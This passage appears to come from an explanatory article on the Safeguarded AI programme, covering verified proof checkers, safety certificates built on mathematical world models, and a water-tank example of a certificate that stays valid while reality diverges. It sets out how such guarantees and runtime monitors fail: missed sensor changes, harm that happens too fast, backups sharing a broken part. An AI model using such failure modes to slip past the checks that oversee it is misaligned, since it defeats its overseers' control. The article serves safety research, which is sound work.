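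These aims may conflict, because parallel processing and database functions add code, and a fault in that code could cause the checker to accept a false theorem. One solution would be to use a fast checker while the agents search and a simple, verified one before anyone relies on the result. Lean's users already do something similar when they run extra kernels on a finished proof.

By May 2026, the programme had committed all its money for tools but still had some to allocate for applications. Ammann presents the common language, the database and the checker as goals, and expects the programme to end in late 2027. The related Imandra checker already exists, and a Safeguarded AI grant paid for part of the work on it.

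### When the model of the world is wrong

The most serious objection to the programme is that a verified checker protects the part least likely to fail. Suppose the valve on the water tank wears out and lets in 1.5 units a minute instead of 1. The level climbs towards 15 and the tank overflows, but the certificate is still valid because it covers only a tank whose valve never adds more than 1 unit a minute.

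Both plans acknowledge the problem. Dalrymple calls the mathematical model the "root of trust" and wants teams of people to audit it. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, so the programme is also funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

The models can also allow for uncertainty. In the tank example, a certificate exists for any inflow up to 1.2 units, since 0.9 × 12 + 1.2 = 12. An auditor can then ask an engineer whether the valve could ever exceed that rate, a much easier question to answer than whether the neural network is safe.

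The other main defence is to compare the model with reality while the system runs. If the tank holds 10 units when the valve fails, the level is 10.5 a minute later, which the model rules out. A monitor could then hand control to a simpler backup system, which would have time to close the valve because the tank would not overflow until the fifth minute. This defence fails if the sensors miss the change, the harm happens too quickly, or the backup depends on the same broken valve.

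The programme's initial focus on cybersecurity makes the objection less serious. Engineers designed the processors and network protocols that a firewall depends on and wrote specifications for them, though real chips can differ from their specifications. The weather and the spread of a disease have no such specifications. A checker can confirm what follows from a model of them, but only observation can show whether the model has left out something important.
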